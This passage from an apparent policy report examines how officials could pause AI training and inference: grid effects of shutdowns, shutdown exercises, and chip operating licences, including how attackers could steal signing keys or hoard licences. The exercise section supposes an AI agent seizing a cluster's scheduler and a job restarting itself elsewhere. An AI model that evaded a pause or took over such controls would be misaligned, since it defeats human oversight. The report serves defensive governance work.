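Two accidents in Virginia show what happens when many data centres leave the grid at once. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

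About 1,500 megawatts of demand then disappeared. NERC found that all of it came from data centres whose own equipment had disconnected them. Many had a control that counts drops in voltage and, after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third drop came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

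Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large amount of demand vanishes, they produce too much power and speed up, which raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal 60 cycles a second. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

In 2024 the frequency reached only 60.047 cycles a second and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. The grid kept working, but its planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so much demand.

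A much bigger accident followed another line failure in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid there and across much of the eastern United States, reported that data centres using about 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which led a second group using about 1,100 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30.

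Nobody was trying to stop the computers on either occasion, and most presumably kept running on backup power. A government that disconnected the same sites to stop AI training would risk the same disturbance to the grid and might not stop any training.

Deliberately taking 100,000 H100s from full load to idle would cut demand on the grid by about 67 megawatts, less than 2% of the loss in the 2026 accident. Switching off all of New Carlisle at once would cut it by 1.1 gigawatts, which is still less than the loss in the 2024 accident. The eastern grid could probably absorb that, though the local network might have trouble.

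Larger sites will be harder to stop suddenly. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, and notes that 2-gigawatt sites are already partly running. If a campus dropped 10 gigawatts at once, the loss would be more than two and a half times as large as the 2026 loss. An order that stopped every large cluster in one region in the same minute could have a similar effect.

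### Stopping the training before the power

Training clusters already change their power use abruptly. At the end of each step, the chips pause their calculations to exchange results, and an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). It jumps back when the next step begins. During the Llama 3 run, Meta saw instant changes of tens of megawatts when all the chips waited for a checkpoint or the whole job started or stopped. The end of a run therefore causes the same kind of drop that already occurs during training, except that power use doesn't rise again afterward.

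In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), including engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warned that the repeated swings could reach hundreds of megawatts and that their timing could matter as much as their size. A turbine's shaft or a long power line has frequencies at which it naturally vibrates, and swings that repeat at one of those frequencies can make the vibrations grow. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations by varying its output by about 200 megawatts, and they ended only when operators took the unit out of service.

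A pause removes this danger because the power swings end when training does. The final drop in power still needs care, since *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that a single sudden change can also set off vibrations that endanger generators.

A cluster can stop training before it cuts its power use. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that keeps chips' power use up by giving them meaningless multiplications whenever their real work falls off. They designed it to smooth power swings during training, and it slows the run by less than 5%. Engineers could use the same method in a shutdown, ending the training within a minute and then letting the chips do useless arithmetic while the power came down at a rate the utility could handle.

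Hardware can also smooth the drop in power use when a cluster stops. NVIDIA lets operators of its GB200 chips limit how fast power use changes, set a minimum level, and delay the drop after work stops. EasyRider, a power supply for racks of AI chips, spreads a sudden drop in power use over tens of seconds.

Protecting the grid therefore doesn't require letting a dangerous run continue. If power fell by 9 megawatts a minute, the cluster in Ohio would take seven to eight minutes to go from full load to idle, and a 1.1-gigawatt site would take about two hours to switch off completely. No training would take place in that time. Officials stopping several sites in one region could end all the training at once and reduce the power one site at a time.

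The electricity meter is a poor guide to whether a run has stopped, because a slow ramp-down keeps the reading high for some time afterwards. Even an idle cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 11 megawatts. Inspectors would learn more from the traffic between the chips, since chips doing useless arithmetic during a ramp-down don't need to exchange results.

The cluster also has to increase its power draw slowly when it restarts. Power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, so the developer should agree on a restart schedule with the utility before resuming the run.

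### Texas's law for large users

Texas already requires some data centres to be ready to disconnect. *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, covers customers connected directly to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. Before connecting one, the utility must have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for cutting the customer's load. It may use the procedure when an electricity shortage forces it to cut off customers to protect the grid. Where feasible, it must confer with the customer to coordinate the reduction. The law exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas sites.

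A data centre can often keep computing while obeying the law. A separate provision covers sites of 75 megawatts or more that can supply at least half of their own demand. During an emergency, the grid operator may direct these sites either to reduce their load or to run their backup generators. Both options help the grid equally, but only reducing load could slow the chips.

The state's utility commission first applied the law to an AI data centre in July 2026. The centre will use 260 megawatts and share a wind farm's grid connection with an earlier one. Utility Dive reported that the commission required the new centre to be able to drop its entire load within 30 minutes of an instruction, using physical breakers if necessary. The grid operator should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable, and the centre may volunteer to respond within ten minutes.

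The developer, Crusoe, argued that such rapid shutdowns could damage its servers and destroy data. According to White & Case, the commission did not reject this claim, but replied that the grid's needs came first and that the company had accepted the risk in return for a faster connection.

Crusoe's point about data is weak for training, because saving a checkpoint takes seconds and the company would have half an hour. Its point about hardware is harder to judge, because published records of interrupted runs mostly cover machines that stayed on. Tests on a few racks could settle the hardware question cheaply.

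The order could make it harder to pause AI by cutting a data centre's grid power. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, told Utility Dive that this kind of site now essentially needs enough backup to run without the grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an untested assumption. If developers respond as he expects, the order will make data centres easier to disconnect but also better able to keep running afterwards. A pause order should therefore require the company to stop the computation, and should leave the grid connection to the utility.

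New rules for the rest of the country will not fill this gap, because they concern the stability of the electricity supply, not what the computers are working on. In July, federal energy regulators ordered the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. According to PJM, standards expected in 2027 should stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid when voltage briefly drops.

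### Why inference is harder to stop

The chips in a training run share one fast network, so they are usually in one building or a few nearby. Officials therefore know where to send the order to pause, and one duty officer may be able to carry it out.

The copies of a released model run at many sites and don't depend on one another. If one copy fails, the others take over its customers while a replacement starts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the start time for servers that generate a model's answers at less than a minute. Cutting the power at one site would therefore barely affect the service.

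To stop inference, the company has to turn off the software that starts new copies of the model and sends requests to them, at every site and every compute provider it rents from. It also needs an accurate list of those places, as OpenAI's slow search for its own unreleased models showed in July.

The effect on the grid is milder than when one large cluster stops, because the fall in demand is spread over many places.

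### What a shutdown exercise should measure

The British amendment would have required data centres to hold regular shutdown exercises. A useful exercise would stop a real training run, because people discussing a shutdown around a table can't find out whether a replica in another building would keep training.

An exercise need not cost much. Saving, stopping and restarting the run in Ohio would take about 11 minutes of the cluster's time, worth about $35,000. Keeping the run stopped for another 30 minutes to see whether anything restarts by itself would add $100,000. Meta's 47 planned interruptions in 54 days suggest that operators could often combine exercises with planned maintenance. But the authority should also order some exercises without warning, at night or on a holiday, when the most experienced engineers are away.

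The best time to test a complete loss of power is before a new site starts its first large run. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued to grid companies in May, recommends testing at full load and no load with the computers installed, and testing circuit breakers and backup generators. It also recommends that grid companies record how fast each site's power can rise and fall, and set up a way to give the site instructions in an emergency. Companies do not have to follow these recommendations, but a law on AI shutdowns could require similar tests and have someone from the AI authority attend.

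The table lists suggested measurements for the run in Ohio. The time limits are examples, and the authority would adjust them after the first few exercises.

| What to measure | A good result | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first call to a confirmed order | Under 10 minutes | Nobody answers, or staff can't tell whether the caller is genuine |
| Time from the confirmed order to the last training step | Under 2 minutes | The count of completed steps keeps rising in one building |
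| Copies of the model generating attempts at tasks | All stopped within 2 minutes | Agents are still sending commands |
| Behaviour during the 30-minute hold | Nothing restarts | The scheduler starts the job again, perhaps at another site |
| Rate at which power falls | Within the limit agreed with the utility | Demand drops all at once |
| Power drawn at the end | About 11 megawatts, from all sources together | The grid meter reads zero but the generators are running |
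| Final checkpoint | Loads, and training continues normally | The file is damaged, or the model's prediction errors jump |
| Other services in the building | No interruption | Customers lose service |
| Time to resume training | Under 15 minutes once power is available | Staff have to rebuild parts of the system by hand |

The authority should collect these results from the equipment's records as well as from the company. For example, if the company reports that training stopped at 10:02 but the storage system recorded a new checkpoint at 10:31, part of the run was probably still going.

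At least one exercise a year should assume that the usual controls don't work. The organisers could forbid staff to use the scheduler, as if an AI agent had taken it over, and time how long staff take to stop the run by cutting network links and switching off racks. Doing this to the whole cluster would risk damage, so the organisers could isolate one replica and cut power only to that one. If staff can't find the right switches, or the doors to the power room depend on a computer they have just turned off, the company should fix the problem and repeat the exercise within a month.

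## Chips that stop working without authorisation

Officials need either the operator's help or access to the building to stop a cluster through its software or power supply. Several researchers have proposed a method that needs neither. Each AI chip would work only while it had a recent digital permission, called an operating licence, and an authority could pause the chip by withholding the next licence.

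### How an operating licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The regulator digitally signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so nobody could forge a licence by taking a chip apart and reading its key.

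The licence is a small file. It contains the chip's identity number, a number for the licence itself, and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, or its last allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. These checks stop an owner from forging, sharing or reusing licences.
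3. It records the licence as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. A chip could slow down instead of halting when its allowance ran out, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes.

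A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a message telling it to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore consider refusing to renew the chip's licence the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. This would work even on stolen chips in an unknown place, because blocking the connection would only keep new licences out.

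Withholding a licence can be a slow way to stop a training run, because a chip with five days left on its licence can work for five more days. A cooperative operator can end the run almost at once. Licences are therefore most useful against an owner who refuses to obey an order or whom officials can't find. Withholding a licence also prevents the chip from being used to answer customers' questions, not just to train models.

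### From a security module to a worldwide pause

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls. If a company had obtained chips illegally, for example, the manufacturer or a regulator could refuse to renew the chips' licences.

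When a chip relies on one security module, an attacker only has to defeat that module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip and routing essential work, such as addition, through them. To renew its allowance, each circuit would generate a random number for the authority to sign. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without disrupting the work that passes through them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

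Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie and colleagues studied, are more ambitious. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and both would be inside a case that erased their secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The second processor could apply detailed rules, such as requiring a licence only for training runs above a certain number of FLOP, while baseline rules always allowed small clusters and approved models to keep working. This design would suit a pause in training much better than switching off whole chips, but it is the hardest of these designs to build.

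In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, says he would first try making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If he were convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would choose a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years. To keep working, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

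Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become six times more efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in compute in about 15 months and a 99% cut in about 31. Progress on algorithms would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need compute for experiments, but the one to two years Buterin suggests is about as long as such a pause could be expected to work. He himself calls it a temporary measure.

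In Buterin's scheme the same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or an army. He considers armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. But because all chips would depend on the same signatures, the three bodies could not pause one dangerous run without stopping all industrial AI chips. Petrie's 2024 licences each apply to a single chip, so they would allow a much narrower pause.

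### A week without signatures

Suppose the 100,000 chips in the invented Ohio cluster each need a weekly licence. The renewals are spread evenly, so about 14,300 licences expire each day. If the authority stops signing, the share of chips still working after d days is

1 − d ÷ 7

This assumes that each chip renews its licence at the last moment. If chips renew three days early, each has between three and ten days left when signing stops, so all of them keep working for at least three more days.

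| Days since signing stopped | Chips working, if they renew at the last moment | Chips working, if they renew three days early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 57% | 100% |
| 4 | 43% | 86% |
| 5 | 29% | 71% |
| 6 | 14% | 57% |
| 7 | 0% | 43% |
| 8 | 0% | 29% |
| 9 | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

A training run would be disrupted sooner than the table suggests. A licence would expire about every six seconds, and most large runs halt when a single chip fails. But engineers could keep the run going by grouping the chips with the most time left. With last-moment renewal, the cluster could still do three and a half days' worth of normal work. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4% of the planned run. With early renewal, it is nearly twice as much.

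An owner who had saved up licences could keep their chips running even longer. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

An accidental failure of the signing service would stop the chips on the same timetable as a deliberate pause. If chips renewed their authorisation at the last moment, a one-day outage would stop a seventh of them and might halt the whole run. Earlier renewal would prevent this, but each day of protection against an outage would also delay a deliberate pause by a day.

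Power cuts make this worse, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off. In the 2025 design, a cluster restarting after a blackout would need fresh licences for all its chips before it could do any work, perhaps while its internet connection was still down. Petrie suggests using satellite links, or carrying the requests and licences by hand. At about 10 kilobytes a chip, the requests for the whole Ohio cluster would fit on a memory stick.

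### Who holds the keys

If one body signs the licences, it alone decides who can use the chips. Several bodies could share that power, but the number of signatures required affects how easily they can pause the chips. If a licence needs signatures from k of n bodies, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

The table shows the choices for three bodies. For the last column, suppose each body independently fails to sign in one week in 1,000, and the chips have no spare days on their licences.

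| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to pause | Keys a thief must steal to prevent a pause | Yearly chance of an accidental stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 1 | About 1 in 19 million |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | About 1 in 6,400 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | About 1 in 7 |

Buterin's scheme, in the last row, makes a pause easy to order and hard to evade, but any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI chips through malice or a broken server. Requiring two signatures instead of three looks like a better balance, at least if the three bodies would agree about a real emergency.

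Proposals differ on who should sign the licences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would have the compute provider sign them. That might help against smuggling, but it is a poor arrangement for a pause, because a provider loses money when its customers stop and may itself be the developer. Petrie argues that chip manufacturers shouldn't decide either, since refusing a licence could bring them bad publicity. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had signed.

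A company can normally disobey a pause order and keep its chips running while it fights the order in court. Licences would remove that option, because the chips would stop unless someone renewed their licences. But an official who was slow to renew could also halt a lawful run. To prevent this, a law could require the signers to renew every licence automatically unless a valid pause order was in force, and let a judge compel them to sign.

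### Attackers and foreign buyers

A signing service would be an attractive target. A thief with the private keys could issue unlimited licences, which would make a pause impossible. A hostile state could disable the service to stop its rival's chips. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again.

Petrie would keep the keys in secure hardware, store backups in several places and use different keys for different batches of chips. These measures protect well against theft and destruction of the keys, but only partly against disruption of the signing service, because the chips are designed to stop when signatures don't arrive. Longer licences would give engineers more time to repair the service but would also make a pause slower to take effect.

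Foreign buyers have good reason to distrust chips that another government can disable. The US government has already cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5, and licences would let it do the same with hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs, letting every country inspect them and requiring several states to approve the rules. CNAS argues that licences don't require secret monitoring or a backdoor in the chip.

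In a later paper, CNAS (2024) gives Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of a mechanism that protects customers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the Secure Enclave helps protect a phone's owner from thieves, whereas an operating licence restricts the chip's owner.

Some buyers might accept licensed chips if export controls would otherwise bar them from buying any. Fewer will accept them on those terms as other countries' chips improve.

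### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check shows where a chip is, but does not need to be able to stop it. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because the network may be busy. According to Petrie and colleagues, the check can typically identify only the country.

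Location checks can become an off switch if the chip is designed to stop when it can't confirm that it is in a permitted place. Whoever runs the servers used for these checks could then disable a chip by not responding to its requests.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would not require chips to stop working without authorisation. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Mondaq reported that the Senate included a companion version in its annual defence bill.

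On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the measure in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the text could appear within days. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

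*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. Periodic audits at the buyer's site could satisfy this requirement. Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require the audits to be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Act would help officials track chips abroad, but it would not cover chips that stay in the United States or let officials pause a training run anywhere.

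Nvidia has opposed off switches more firmly than tracking. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers could exploit them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said, however, that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,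 2026) lists this among several compliance measures that Nvidia announced before its chief executive testified to Congress.

Reber's objection to off switches is stronger than the argument that tracking is infeasible, which is now hard to defend. Supporters of licences can answer that nobody could send a licensed chip a command to stop, but if a hacker blocked the signatures, the chips would still stop after a few days. Governments would have to decide whether the ability to pause was worth that risk.

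### What exists, and how long the rest would take

Companies already sell some of the technology these chips would need. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel chips. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks that its built-in software is genuine and blocks a return to older versions. From this, Petrie concluded that the H100 probably has the main features needed for basic licensing. Researchers have also used existing secure hardware to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

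The complete systems exist only as written designs. Neither of Petrie's papers reports a licence stopping a working cluster, and Buterin described his three-signature chip in a few paragraphs. The study of flexible guarantees, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists the second processor and the rules it would apply as work still to do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding protections to existing hardware, or giving the job to the component that connects a server to the network.

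Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version, which changes only the chip's built-in software, might take three months to demonstrate and could reach existing chips within a year. CNAS expected leading companies to need 18 months to four years for properly secured hardware.

CNAS warns that today's commercial protections are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. How much this matters depends on the owner. Seals that reveal tampering and occasional inspections might deter an American company that fears prosecution, but a government that didn't mind being caught would be much harder to stop.

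Chips already in use are a further obstacle. If every new chip had a licence system, no old chips were retired, and the world's computing power doubled each year, the share of computing power without licences would fall to a half after one year and to a tenth after about three years and four months. A pause could not achieve even the 90% cut that Buterin wanted until then. Adding CNAS's estimate of the time needed to develop the system gives a total of about five to seven years.

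Firmware updates could shorten the wait. Petrie suggests that governments require owners to install them, or that manufacturers make them a condition of the warranty. Frontier developers also tend to use the newest chips, so licences could cover the largest runs well before they covered most of the world's computing power. A developer that lost its licences could try to continue on older chips, and officials would need records of who owned those chips to find the run.
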